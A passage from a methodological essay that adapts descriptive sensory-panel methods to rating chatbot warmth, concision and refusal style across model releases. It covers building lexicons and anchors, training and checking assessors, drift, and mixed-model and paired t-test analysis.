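Different people have to apply the definition the same way. Two of the researchers behind *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested their own agreement by reading 101 pairs of chatbot responses. For each pair, they decided whether each of ten traits was relevant and, if so, which response had more of it. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.79 for which response was more verbose, counting only pairs where both thought verbosity was relevant. It was only 0.09 for whether "more polite" was relevant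 at all.

Automated judges can disagree about a vague trait too. Findeis and his co-authors had two models compare GPT-5.1's responses with GPT-4o's for "more casual language", on a scale from −1 to 1. One model scored the difference at 0.03 and the other at 0.63. The judges had no definition beyond those words, so one may have counted slang and the other contractions.

An attribute also needs examples at both ends. If nobody can find or write one response that clearly has a lot of the quality and another that clearly has little, the term is probably too vague to rate. A single scale with an example at each end avoids the inconsistencies that can arise from rating two opposite words separately. When Findeis and colleagues compared two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, one scored 0.97 for "more verbose" but −0.75 for "more concise". With true opposites, the second score would have been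 −0.97. The judge probably marked concision as irrelevant to a pair of responses more often than verbosity.

Finally, an attribute has to vary between models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, looked for hedged refusals, such as "I don't think I can do this", in 16 language models, because people often soften refusals that way. They found none, so a panel would learn little from rating those models' refusals for hedging. The panel should check for variation across a wide range of models, not just the two versions under study, because those two may score the same simply because tuning didn't change that attribute.

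### How a panel builds a lexicon

Heymann and her co-authors describe how a panel can draw up its own list of descriptive words. On the first day, assessors get two or three samples that differ as much as possible, so they feel able to do the task. They silently write down words for the differences, then read them aloud while the panel leader writes them on a board, groups similar ones, and marks those that several people used. This takes about an hour. The panel repeats the exercise with other samples, which are often more alike, until it has seen them all.

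The panel usually shortens the list from the third session on. It keeps words that almost everybody used and merges synonyms. Words that only a few people used but that seem to describe a real difference are harder to decide on. Keeping all of them would tire the assessors, so the leader has to negotiate which ones to keep. One vocabulary for cheddar cheese started with 240 terms and ended with 27.

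For language models, the samples should include responses from models other than the two versions under study. Two versions of one friendly chatbot may never produce a cold response, and the panel needs to have seen one. The prompts should also vary, because panelists who have read only recipes are unlikely to suggest words for describing refusals.

People outside the panel can suggest words too. Huang, Van Rijn and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Similarities and Divergences in Conversational Tones in Humans and LLMs*, had one participant name the tone of a sentence and another write a new sentence in that tone, and repeated this for 50 rounds. The tone words came from the participants rather than from a list the researchers had chosen. The study had 1,339 participants, but a developer could run a few rounds with colleagues before the panel first meets.

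Next, the panel finds anchors, and in doing so often discovers that its members have been using words differently. In one wine panel, most assessors smelled blackberry jam while one insisted on violets. When the leader produced both, he realized that he had been calling blackberry jam "violets". In another case, several assessors agreed that a sample smelled "woody", but when the leader offered them oak chips in wine, it turned out that some had meant the smell of a forest floor. The panel replaced "woody" with "oak" and "mushroom". The same problem could easily arise with "robotic" if some assessors mean stiff wording and others mean stock phrases.

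Several candidates are worth trying for each anchor. To find one for the apple smell of a Chardonnay, a panel leader prepared nine mixtures, and assessors rated how closely each matched what they meant by "apple", from 1 for an exact match to 9 for no resemblance. A mixture with 12.5 grams of chopped Granny Smith had a median rating of 1.5, while one with 8 grams had 6.5. Candidate responses are much easier to produce than candidate smells, so a text panel should be able to compare several instead of using the first example somebody thinks of.

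Outsiders can also use anchors to learn what the panel meant by a term. The term "bourbon" in a study of Sauvignon blanc makes little sense until one learns that its anchor was hexanol, a chemical that smells grassy. Heymann and colleagues regard a purely verbal definition as a last resort. They used one for a fecal smell in chocolate milk after assessors smelled a real sample once and declined to smell it again. Text anchors are easier to share, because a developer can publish them in full and another panel will read exactly the same words. The developer has to publish the prompt as well, since a reply that seems curt after a message about a bereavement may be ordinary after a question about train times.

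The last step is to try out the entries and revise them. Li and colleagues did this for their refusal codebook in three rounds of 20 to 25 responses each, discussing every disagreement before rewriting the rules. Two of them then independently coded 100 new responses. On the 77 that both considered refusals, their average kappa for features of wording was 0.95. That is high, but both coders had helped develop the codebook, and people who have only read it would probably agree less.

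### Panel-made terms, fixed terms and checklists

In Quantitative Descriptive Analysis (QDA), which Herbert Stone, Joel Sidel and others created in the early 1970s, a panel of assessors agrees on its own terms in everyday language, such as "bitterness" rather than "alkalinity". Each assessor then rates the samples alone, several times, by marking a point on a line. QDA works well for comparing samples within one study, but a second panel that makes its own list six months later may mean something different by "warmth".

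The Spectrum method, which Gail Civille and others created later in that decade, fixes the terms and scales in advance. Assessors learn an existing lexicon with absolute scales, so a rating of 6 should mean the same intensity on any panel. Heymann and colleagues compare developing one's own terms to learning a language as a child, and working from a fixed list to learning one as an adult. The fixed list usually takes longer to teach. Heymann and colleagues also note that different descriptive panels tend to produce very consistent data despite their different training, so a developer can choose a method mainly by what it wants to compare.

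Check-all-that-apply lists are for people with no training. Each person reads a response and ticks every word on a list that fits it, and the tester compares how many people ticked each word for each version. This is quick, and it shows whether ordinary readers notice what the panel reports. But ticks don't measure intensity. If 90 of 100 people tick "warm" for both versions, the model could still have gone from friendly to gushing. An empty box may also mean either that the reader decided the word didn't fit or that they skipped it. Shuffling the list for each person at least stops the same words from always coming last.

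Trained assessors can use tick boxes too, for qualities that are either present or absent. Li and her co-authors treat most features in their codebook this way, and tell coders to leave a feature out if they are unsure.

### Entries for warmth and concision

A panel could start from the draft entries below. Both anchors for an attribute answer the same request with the same information, so that assessors don't learn to associate warmth with, say, better advice.

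| Attribute | Definition | Low anchor | High anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Friendliness or concern for the user that the wording expresses | To a user whose airline has cancelled a flight: "Request a refund on the airline's website." | "Oh no, what a horrible start to your trip! You can request a refund on the airline's website. I hope you get away soon." |
| Concision | How small a share of the words goes beyond what the request needs | To a user who wants to boil an egg: "There are many ways to boil an egg, and the best one depends on your preferences. One popular method is to put it in boiling water for eight minutes. With practice, you'll find what works for you." | "Put it in boiling water for eight minutes." |

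Stock sympathy is a hard case for rating warmth. Suppose a model says "I'm so sorry you're going through this" both to a user whose father has died and to one whose printer has jammed. Under the definition above, the two replies are equally warm. To check for what they call canned empathy, Wu and colleagues suggest asking whether the reassurance addresses the particulars. That question is useful, but it concerns a quality other than warmth, so a panel that cares about the difference should add an attribute for how well the sympathy fits the situation.

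Warmth also doesn't require agreement. "I'm worried about this loan, because it would cost you more than the car is worth" is a warm response to someone who wants to hear that the loan is a good idea. A panel that confuses warmth with agreement could report that a model has become colder when it has only become more candid. Sycophancy needs its own entry. Assessors can't rate it from the wording alone because, as Wu and his co-authors explain, somebody has to check what the model endorsed against what the situation warranted. Assessors would therefore need the facts of each case beside the response.

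Concision, which is easy to confuse with length, depends on the share of a response's words that are surplus. Suppose a user asks what year the Berlin Wall fell, and the model responds: "The fall of the Berlin Wall is one of the most important events in modern history. It fell in 1989. Understanding when it happened can provide useful context." The user needed four of these 28 words, so 86 percent are surplus. A 600-word guide to appealing a parking fine is over twenty times as long, but if 30 of its words are surplus, it is much more concise, because that is only 5 percent.

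The warm reply in the warmth anchors shows a problem with this definition, because readers could reasonably disagree about whether its extra words, such as "I hope you get away soon", are padding. The simplest rule is to ignore greetings, praise and sympathy when rating concision, since the warmth scale already covers them. This is somewhat arbitrary, but without a written rule some assessors would count these words and others wouldn't. Even with the rule, the two ratings may still be correlated, which complicates the later analysis.

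Assessors also have to decide what a request needs. A beginner who asks how to boil an egg may need to know that the water should cover it. Before the ratings start, the panel can agree on a short list of points that a sufficient answer to each prompt would include. Leaving out a needed point doesn't make a response less concise, so the panel needs a separate attribute for completeness.

### Entries for refusal manner

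Refusal manner is too broad to be one attribute. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to each of their 16 models and had GPT-5.5 label the refusals, after checking its labels against their own. The figures for three OpenAI releases show how differently the parts of a refusal can change:

| Share of refusals that | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline openly | 90% | 98% | 98% |
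| Give a reason | 8% | 77% | 91% |
| Apologize | 94% | 40% | 4% |
| Call the request wrong | 4% | 55% | 61% |
| Offer other help | 4% | 52% | 85% |
| Carry out an alternative | 7% | 66% | 39% |

A panel that rated only how polite the refusals were might have found little change, because apologies disappeared while offers of help increased. These shifts are far larger than ordinary variation. When the researchers collected responses again from 13 models, with a partly new set of prompts, the shares changed by an average of 3.4 percentage points. But the three releases differ in much more than preference tuning, so the table can't show what caused the shifts.

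The anchors below all respond to a user who wants a fake doctor's note to get out of work.

| Attribute | Definition | Low anchor | High anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitness | How openly the response declines | A paragraph about how sick leave works, with no mention of the fake note | "I won't write a fake doctor's note." |
| Reason given | How specifically the response explains why the model declines | "I can't help with that." | "I can't help with that, because your employer could check the note with the clinic and you could lose your job." |
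| Apology | How much regret the response expresses about declining | "I can't write that." | "I'm really sorry, but I can't write that. I wish I could." |
| Moral judgment | How strongly the response presents the request or the user as wrong | "I can't write a fake note." | "I can't write a fake note. Faking one is dishonest, and you should be ashamed of asking." |
| Alternative offered | How much usable help the response provides in place of what the user wanted | "I can't write that." | "I can't write that, but you could send this: 'I need to take Friday off for personal reasons.'" |

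Explicitness is hardest to code when a response gives a partial answer without openly refusing. Suppose a user asks for a doctor's note, and the response explains what such notes usually contain but neither provides one nor says that the model has declined. Under the codebook by Li and colleagues, if the response delivers a recognizable part of what the user wanted, coders count it as partial compliance and don't label its manner. If it delivers only related information, they label it an implicit refusal with an alternative. Two careful readers could easily disagree about which category fits a vague answer.

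If assessors rated explicitness only for the responses they recognized as refusals, a version that had replaced open refusals with vague answers would seem to have become more willing to help. A panel can avoid this problem by rating explicitness for every response that doesn't complete the request and giving vague answers the lowest rating. A response can also state that the model can't do something and then do it, so assessors should decide what the response delivered before they look at how it declines.

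Li and her colleagues tell coders to ignore the opening phrase in "As an AI language model, I can't do that", so the refusal counts as giving no reason, even though the phrase sounds like a reason. The kind of reason matters too, and it is better recorded with tick boxes than on a scale. Across their 16 models, the reason given was harm, ethics or the law in 70 percent of refusals, the model's rules in 6 percent, and a lack of ability in 1 percent. The other 23 percent gave no reason.

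The word "sorry" is an unreliable sign of apology. "I'm sorry you're feeling so ill" expresses sympathy and belongs under warmth, while "Unfortunately, I can't write that" expresses mild regret about declining without using the word.

Expressions of concern can imply moral judgment. One user in the study asked for a tutorial on paralyzing someone with a knife. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined and encouraged the user to see a mental health professional about any thoughts of harming others. The judge labelled this as empathy, but Li and colleagues argue that such responses treat the request as a sign of illness or moral deficiency and can feel like condemnation. Yet their rule for a negative stance requires open criticism, so concern alone wouldn't count. Calling a request "inappropriate" counts, but noting that it involves sexual content does not. A panel could keep this strict rule, which is easier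 to apply consistently, and record implied criticism in comments.

Many refusals end with a line such as "Let me know if there's anything else I can help with". As an alternative, this belongs near the low anchor because the user can't do anything with it. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.3, offers of other help became more common, while alternatives that the model actually carried out became less common. An average rating might hide these opposite changes, so it makes sense to add one tick box for offers of other help and another for alternatives carried out.

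### How users react to styles of refusal

Assessors describe refusals without judging whether people like them, so a developer needs other evidence to decide which changes matter. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 480 Americans eight responses each. For each response, participants imagined either a harmless or a harmful motive for asking. The model complied fully, refused flatly, refused with an explanation, suggested something else, or gave general information without the specifics or an open refusal.

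The last of these, which Zheng and her co-authors call partial compliance, was the best-received way of not fulfilling a request. It lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction, relative to full compliance, by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Explanations and redirections fell in between. Ratings depended heavily on whether the response matched what participants expected, and hardly at all on their supposed motive alone.

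These results don't show which attribute people were reacting to. The partial answers were less explicit than the flat refusals, but they also contained more information. People may have liked the information without caring about, or even noticing, the missing refusal. An experiment that varied explicitness and alternatives separately could show which mattered. The participants were also playing a role in a single exchange. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study of people seeking mental health support, which treats refusal as an experience that unfolds over a conversation.

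Popularity alone doesn't justify adopting a style. Participants liked full compliance best even when their imagined motive was harmful, and a deliberately vague answer may leave users unaware that the model is withholding something. A developer may also want to change a style regardless of what users prefer. For example, Li and her colleagues found moral criticism in around 40 percent of refusals to requests about suicide and self-harm, although clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgmental attitude.

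Zheng and colleagues also had five reward models and GPT-4o score the same kinds of response. The models often scored partial compliance lowest of the refusal styles, and several ranked flat refusals first when the user's motive was harmful. Tuning with such a reward would probably make open refusals more common, even if the developer had no preference about how explicit refusals should be.

### Attributes that software proposes

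A language model can also read pairs of responses and suggest how they differ. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) built VibeCheck, an early tool of this kind, to turn users' vague sense of a model's character into measurements. They define a "vibe" as an axis on which two texts can differ perceptibly, with a description of each end, such as "formal" and "friendly". A useful vibe should be defined well enough that different judges agree on it, and it should distinguish the two models and help predict which response users prefer.

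In a typical run, GPT-4o reads 20 prompts with both models' responses, five at a time, and proposes axes. The software keeps those that come up most often. Two other models then judge a separate set of responses. They see each pair twice, in both orders, and if a judge's answer depends on the order, it counts as a tie. A pair scores 1 if model A's response is higher on the axis, −1 if it is lower, and 0 for a tie. The average over all prompts is the separability score:

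$$\text{separability} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p \in D} \nu(p, o_A, o_B)$$

Here $D$ is the set of prompts, $o_A$ and $o_B$ are the two responses to prompt $p$, and $\nu$ is the score for the pair. If model A is friendlier on 60 of 100 prompts, model B on 20, and the rest are ties, separability is 0.4. VibeCheck drops axes with a separability below 0.05 or a kappa between judges below 0.2. It then searches for new axes in the pairs where the remaining axes failed to identify the models.

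These cut-offs are lenient, since a kappa of 0.2 is weak agreement. VibeCheck also doesn't filter axes by whether they predict preferences. Dunlap and colleagues assume the axes do, because they asked GPT-4o for useful differences. A sensory panel wouldn't want this filter, because it would remove changes that divide users evenly. The results support asking separately whether axes distinguish the models and whether they predict preferences. In a comparison of Llama 3 70B with GPT-4, the axes identified the model 80 percent of the time but predicted users' preferences only 61 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50.

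Dunlap and her co-authors also compared VibeCheck's findings with those of an earlier study, in which 200 annotators read answers by humans and by ChatGPT and identified ten differences. VibeCheck found most of them, including that ChatGPT was more formal and expressed less emotion. It missed that ChatGPT sometimes made up facts, and that it stuck strictly to the question while people digressed. The researchers attribute both misses to GPT-4o, which proposed the axes, because the missed differences involve weaknesses of GPT models. If they are right, a developer that uses its own model to look for side effects may overlook the ones that the model shares.

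VibeCheck's list would also need editing before a panel could use it. Three of its top ten axes were that ChatGPT's answers were longer and more informative, more thorough, and more comprehensive. A panel would soon merge these. Some of the matches with human findings are generous. For example, the researchers paired "cautious to give advice" with the annotators' finding that ChatGPT showed less bias and harmful information.

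Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, used 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena to identify attributes that people prefer. They told GPT-4o which response the user had preferred in each comparison and asked for likely reasons. GPT-4o then sorted the 4,469 distinct reasons into 230 categories. They kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1 percent of comparisons, which covered more than 89 percent of the original reasons. Clarity came up in 48 percent of comparisons, thoroughness in 39 percent and concision in 15 percent.

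These categories are based on GPT-4o's guesses about why people liked something. When 50 human raters saw some of the comparisons with a list of possible reasons, they picked GPT-4o's reason more than 70 percent of the time, so the guesses were at least plausible. Many of the categories would still not work as attributes. "Clarity", for example, combines 474 different reasons and, like "accuracy", is a word of praise.

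The categories do have some connection to behavior. Vodrahalli and colleagues used DPO to tune two small models on the comparisons in each category, and the models improved significantly on nearly 40 percent of the categories. Tuning on the "concise" comparisons shortened responses by 60 percent, but length alone doesn't show whether the lost words were needed. If a request needs 150 words and tuning cuts the response from 250 words to 100, at least 50 needed words are gone. The tuning may have made the models more concise, less complete or both, and a panel that rated concision and completeness separately could tell which.

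Newer tools test their findings more carefully. *Feedback Forensics* lets users choose a fixed list of 40 traits or have the software look for new ones. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a language model notes the differences within each pair of responses, and the software groups similar notes and turns each group into a statement such as "Model A does X more". *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) adds a test of each description. One model typically reads 20 pairs of responses and describes a difference in words. Another model then reads single responses to different prompts, without being told which version wrote them, and scores how well each fits the description of one version or the other. A description that fits the first 20 pairs only by chance should fail this test.

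Statements like these are good candidates for a lexicon, as are the words on the panel leader's board. Somebody still has to define each one, find anchors for it, and check that people can perceive it.

### Discovered and fixed vocabularies

Discovery is the only way to find a quality that nobody expected. A list of attributes written in advance would not have included how often a chatbot mentions goblins. OpenAI counted uses of "goblin" and "gremlin", but a later search found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The useful attribute was something like "creatures that have nothing to do with the subject", and it took several rounds of searching to identify.

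A fixed list can distort ratings as well as miss differences. Assessors who notice a difference that isn't on the list may express it through an attribute that is, which sensory scientists call dumping. For example, if the later version has started ending responses with a question and the list has no entry for this, assessors may rate that version as warmer. Heymann and colleagues recommend adding a line labelled "Other", where assessors can name a quality and rate it.

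Panels can compare changes across releases only if they use fixed terms. If one panel reports that an update made the model "friendlier" and the next reports that another update made it "more personable", nobody can tell whether the second change added to the first. Findeis and his co-authors kept both the list of traits and the reference model the same, so they could track those traits over about a year of releases and conclude that ChatGPT's personality had been less stable than Claude's or Gemini's.

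Sensory scientists who study a product for several years let the first year's panel make its own terms, then teach those terms to later panels as a fixed list. A developer could do the same with perhaps a dozen core attributes, and hold a short session before each release in which assessors or software look for new qualities. Each new quality should get its own entry, because widening the definition of an old entry would make its past ratings useless for comparison.

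When a panel adds an attribute, it can also rate last year's responses for it, which would be much harder to do with food. A developer that keeps the responses from every release, along with the prompts and settings, can mix some of them with the new ones and have assessors rate them all blind. If assessors first notice the closing questions in October, these ratings can show whether the questions began in the spring.

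## How to train a panel and check its ratings

A lexicon defines "warmth", but some assessors may still apply the definition carelessly or in their own way, so the panel leader has to test the panel before anyone relies on its ratings. *Practice guide for sensory panel training Part 3* (Meier, Bongartz and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual criteria. Assessors should rate different products differently, rate the same product similarly each time, and agree reasonably well with one another.

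An assessor can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. Suppose four people rate the warmth of a plain response and of a friendlier rewrite, from 0 to 10, and rate both again three weeks later:

| Assessor | Plain | Plain, again | Friendlier | Friendlier, again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chloe | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Dev | 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

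Ana has no obvious problem. Ben repeats his ratings perfectly, but only because he gives everything a 5, which is why Meier and his co-authors advise against looking at repeatability alone. Chloe's averages differ in the right direction, but her ratings are erratic. Dev notices the difference and rates it consistently, so he has probably misread the scale or understands warmth differently, and a short conversation may be enough to correct this.

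Agreement among panelists is a weak check on its own. A complex food has no known true value for a quality like fruitiness, so sensory scientists use the panel's average as a substitute. If the whole panel shares a misunderstanding, its members will agree and all be wrong. With a text panel, a tester can catch this by editing a response and checking the ratings against the known change.

### Screening and training

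Sensory scientists disagree about how much to screen assessors. Meier and colleagues recommend screening two to three times as many people as the panel needs. Heymann and colleagues screen very little. In more than 30 years of training panels, they have found that essentially anyone who is motivated can learn the task if they turn up and follow instructions. They also cite a study in which screening seemed to make panels worse, perhaps because a tedious selection process puts people off. They still recommend testing for an ability the task clearly requires, such as color vision for judging color. For a text panel, that would be the ability to read comfortably in the language of the responses.

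A short screening test also rejects many good applicants. Suppose applicants read 20 pairs of responses, pick the warmer one in each, and need 15 right to pass. Only 2 percent of guessers will pass, but 38 percent of applicants whose long-run accuracy is 75 percent will fail. A lenient test that removes people who are close to guessing, followed by a stricter check after training, would reject fewer good applicants.

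Professional experience isn't necessarily an advantage. Heymann and her co-authors found it frustrating to retrain wine judges and coffee tasters, and often easier to train people new to the product. Staff who review chatbot responses for a living may be similarly hard to retrain, since they are used to judging whether a response is good.

Once a panel has agreed on its anchors, its members practice identifying them blind by matching coded samples to a list of attributes. Heymann's panels repeat this before every session, often with instant feedback from a computer. Mistakes are extremely rare after the first few sessions, so if someone's accuracy suddenly drops, the leader should find out why. When the samples are text, readers soon recognize the anchors. They can remember that the reply about the cancelled flight is the warm one without thinking about warmth. The leader therefore needs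 several equivalent examples for each anchor, including some that assessors haven't seen.

Assessors then practice rating, again with feedback. They can see how their rating compares with the panel's average or, for an edited response, which way the edit should have moved the rating. The second is safer, because comparing people with the average only teaches them to agree. Practice responses should come from other models or older releases, because assessors who learn in training that the later version is friendlier will expect the same in the real test.

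How long training takes depends on the panel. Djekic, Lorenzo and colleagues (2021), in *Review on characteristics of trained sensory panels in food science*, looked at 179 panels in recent food research. They cite recommendations ranging from 10 hours to more than 100 and suggest at least 10, but argue that the panel's performance should decide when training ends. For 44 percent of the panels, the only information about experience and competence was that the panel was "trained", and only about 12 percent of the papers reported validating the training. Because the word "trained" guarantees so little, a developer who publishes panel results should include the results of checks on the panel's performance.

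### Test responses altered by a known amount

Food scientists sometimes "spike" a sample, for example by adding vanilla aroma to a dessert, to find out whether assessors notice. A text panel can do the same with edited responses:

| Attribute | Alteration | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Concision | Cut 20 percent of the words, all of them surplus | The information the user needs |
| Apology | Add "I'm sorry, but" to a refusal | The reason and any alternative |
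| Warmth | Add a sentence of concern for the user | The advice |
| Reason given | Delete the explanation from a refusal | How openly the response declines |

The last column matters because an edit can easily change more than the tester intended. In an example from Meier and colleagues, an assessor correctly noticed the salt added to a tomato juice but also rated its fruitiness differently, and the salt may have actually changed the fruitiness too.

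Shortening is an especially easy edit to get wrong. Suppose a response has 250 words, of which 75 are surplus. Cutting 50 surplus words lowers the surplus from 30 percent of the response to 12.5 percent, which makes it much more concise. Cutting 50 needed words raises the surplus to 37.5 percent, which makes the response shorter but less concise by the panel's definition. An assessor who rates it less concise is right, but a tester who looked only at the word count would mark the rating wrong.

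If a language model writes the shortened responses, raters may also recognize them by its phrasing. The tester can have the same model rewrite the comparison responses at their original length, so that both responses in each pair have gone through the same process.

The assessor should read the two responses in a pair in different sessions, mixed in with ordinary responses, or the shared wording will be obvious. A pair counts as a miss if the altered response didn't get the higher rating (or the lower one, for a deletion). An assessor who can't perceive the change will still get up to half the pairs right by luck. One who is right on 8 of 10 pairs could have a long-run accuracy from 44 to 97 percent, so the leader should combine results from several sessions before dropping anyone.

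Using edits of several sizes, such as cuts of 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent, shows how small a change the panel can detect, which makes a null result easier to interpret. If the panel reliably notices 20 percent cuts but not 10 percent cuts, and then finds no difference in concision between two versions, a change as large as a 20 percent cut is unlikely, but a 10 percent cut is quite possible.

This inference assumes that the panel notices real changes about as easily as it notices edits. But tuning may spread a change thinly over many sentences, or alter several qualities at once. Assessors who see too many edited responses may also start looking for added apologies, so perhaps editing one response in ten is enough.

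### Drift

Assessors' standards can change over time, so a panel that passed its checks in March may not be reliable in September. According to Djekic and colleagues, the international standard ISO 8586 calls for checking assessors' skills twice a year and retraining anyone who has been away for six weeks or more. Ideally, assessors take part every week. None of the papers in the review reported meeting these conditions.

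Drift matters less when assessors rate both versions in the same sessions, because a general change in how they use the scale affects both equally. It is a serious problem when releases are rated months apart. Suppose a panel gave one release an average warmth of 5.0 in March and the next release 5.6 in September. If the panel also rerates some of the March responses in September, and their average has risen from 5.0 to 5.5, only 0.1 of the 0.6-point increase remains after correcting for drift. Chatbot users' standards may drift even without a panel, since a tone that seemed effusive two years ago can come to seem normal.

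An assessor can also fail because the material has changed. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked five people who often used chatbots for writing to judge whether articles were by humans or AI. One of them spotted at least 87 percent of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17 percent of those by OpenAI's newer o1-pro, and none when o1-pro was instructed to sound more human. This assessor had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author, which a check using only old responses would have missed. The leader therefore needs old responses to detect changes in the assessors' standards, and edited responses from the current versions to check whether the assessors' skills still apply.

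### The rating model

With a panel that passes these checks, the analysis can begin. Sensory scientists usually treat a rating as a sum of several parts:

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + v_i + a_j + (va)_{ij} + e_{ijk}$$

The rating that assessor $j$ gives to the $k$-th response from version $i$ is modeled as the sum $\mu + v_i + a_j + (va)_{ij} + e_{ijk}$. The overall average is $\mu$, and $v_i$ is the effect of the version, which the developer wants to know. The assessor effect $a_j$ is how high that person's ratings tend to be in general. The version-by-assessor interaction $(va)_{ij}$ is how far the person's view of that version departs from the panel's. The error $e_{ijk}$ is everything else, including the ordinary variation between responses.

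An assessor who gives high ratings to everything does no harm, because $a_j$ cancels out when the tester subtracts one version's average from the other's. Disagreement about the versions doesn't cancel. Pødenphant, Kristensen and Brockhoff (2018), in *The Multiplicative Mixed Model with the mumm R Package*, give the variance of the difference between two products' averages. With $R$ assessors who each rate $K$ responses from each version, it is

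$$\frac{2\sigma_{va}^2}{R} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{RK}$$

where $\sigma_{va}$ is the standard deviation of the interaction and $\sigma_e$ that of the error. More reading per assessor reduces only the second term. Say $\sigma_{va}$ is 0.5 points and $\sigma_e$ is 1.5. If ten assessors each rate 10 responses per version, the standard error of the difference is 0.31 points. Having each of them rate 1,000 responses per version would reduce it to 0.22, but so would doubling the panel to 20 people who rate 10 each.

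### Why the test uses the interaction

The usual way to test for a version effect is to compare the variation between versions with some measure of noise. The measure should be the interaction, for a reason that is easiest to see from the average values of the two mean squares (sums of squared deviations divided by their degrees of freedom). If the true difference between versions is $\delta$, these are

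$$\text{version: } \sigma_e^2 + K\sigma_{va}^2 + \tfrac{RK}{2}\delta^2 \qquad \text{interaction: } \sigma_e^2 + K\sigma_{va}^2$$

When $\delta$ is zero, the version and interaction mean squares are equal on average, so a version mean square far above the interaction mean square is evidence of a real difference between versions. The error mean square averages only $\sigma_e^2$, so dividing by it would make disagreement between assessors look like a difference between versions.

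For example, suppose some readers find exclamation marks warm and others find them fake, and the two opinions balance out across all readers. A panel of ten will nearly always contain a few more of one kind. With the standard deviations above, a test against the error would wrongly show a change in warmth about 18 percent of the time with 10 responses per version and 40 percent of the time with 40. The rate rises because the additional responses make the tester more certain about what these ten people think.

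Testing against the interaction can change a study's conclusions. Heymann and colleagues describe 11 trained panelists who each rated six Cabernet Sauvignon wines four times. The wines seemed to differ in burning aroma when tested against the error (F = 2.74, p = 0.02), but the difference was not significant when tested against the panelist-by-wine interaction (F = 1.40, p = 0.24). The panelists evidently disagreed about which wines had a stronger burning aroma. Differences in herbal aroma remained significant after the same correction. Heymann's laboratory makes this correction only when the interaction is itself significant, but a small panel can easily miss a real interaction, so it is safer to correct every time.

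### A paired t-test

With two versions, all this reduces to a familiar test. The tester averages each assessor's ratings for each version and subtracts, which leaves one number per assessor. The test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{D}}{s_D/\sqrt{R}}$$

where $\bar{D}$ is the average of these differences and $s_D$ their standard deviation. Squaring $t$ gives exactly the version mean square divided by the interaction mean square.

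Suppose ten assessors' differences in warmth are 0.9, 0.4, 1.3, −0.2, 0.7, 1.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.5 and 1.4. The average is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.51. The sample size for this test is the number of assessors, even if they read hundreds of responses, so with ten assessors $t$ is 4.3 and the p-value is about 0.002. The 95 percent interval for the change in warmth runs from 0.33 to 1.07 points.

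The power of the test depends on the number of assessors and on how large the true difference is relative to the standard deviation of their individual differences. For a two-sided test with a 5 percent false-positive risk, 80 percent power requires:

| Assessors | True difference needed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1.44 |
| 8 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.66 |

If the true difference is only half a standard deviation, ten assessors will detect it 29 percent of the time.

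The divisor here, unlike the one in d-prime, is the variation between people's averages, which the tester can reduce. With the values of $\sigma_{va}$ and $\sigma_e$ used above, it is 0.97 points if each assessor reads 10 responses per version and 0.78 if each reads 40. Training may reduce it further by bringing assessors closer to a shared meaning of "warmth". Without closer agreement, it can't fall below 0.71, however many responses they read.

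Some apparent disagreement between assessors comes from differences in how much of the scale they use. Pødenphant and colleagues reanalyzed data from eight assessors who rated 12 combinations of television set and picture. In their ratings of how much of the picture the screen cut off, differences in scale use explained essentially all of the interaction between assessor and product. When the panel as a whole reported a gap of 1 point between two products, one assessor typically reported a gap of 1.85 and another 0.39, although they apparently perceived much the same thing.

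Their model separates scale use from real disagreement by checking whether an assessor stretches or shrinks every gap by the same factor. With only two versions, each assessor supplies a single gap, so this check is impossible, but edited responses can help here as well. If an assessor's ratings move twice as far as the panel's average on all the test edits, a gap twice the average between the two versions probably reflects the same habit. The paired t-test remains valid without adjusting for this, because stretching a difference of zero still gives zero, but it may lose some power.

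### When prompts are a sample too

The paired t-test treats the assessors as a sample of possible readers. If they all rate responses to the same prompts, it doesn't treat those prompts as a sample of possible prompts, so the conclusion applies only to the prompts and responses used in the study. Developers usually want a conclusion that also covers other prompts and responses.

Let $\tau_A$ be the standard deviation of the version difference between assessors, $\tau_P$ its standard deviation between prompts, and $\sigma$ the remaining error in a single rating. Following the approach of Judd and colleagues, the variance of the overall difference when $R$ assessors each rate one response per version to the same $P$ prompts is

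$$\frac{\tau_A^2}{R} + \frac{\tau_P^2}{P} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{RP}$$

The paired t-test leaves out the middle term, because a prompt that happens to favor one version moves every assessor's average in the same direction. Suppose there are 10 assessors and 20 prompts, with $\tau_A$ at 0.7 points, $\tau_P$ at 1.5 and $\sigma$ at 1.2. Even if the versions are equally warm over all the prompts users might send, the paired t-test will show a difference about 21 percent of the time.

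A mixed-effects model corrects this, but the panel then has 80 percent power only if the true difference is at least about 1.2 points. With 20 prompts, even a thousand assessors couldn't reliably detect a difference much smaller than 1 point.

The better solution, as with discrimination tests, is to give each assessor different prompts and new responses. Chance differences between prompts then show up as differences between assessors, so the simple paired t-test is valid again. In this example, the test needs a true difference of only about 0.9 points, and no assessor has to read more responses.

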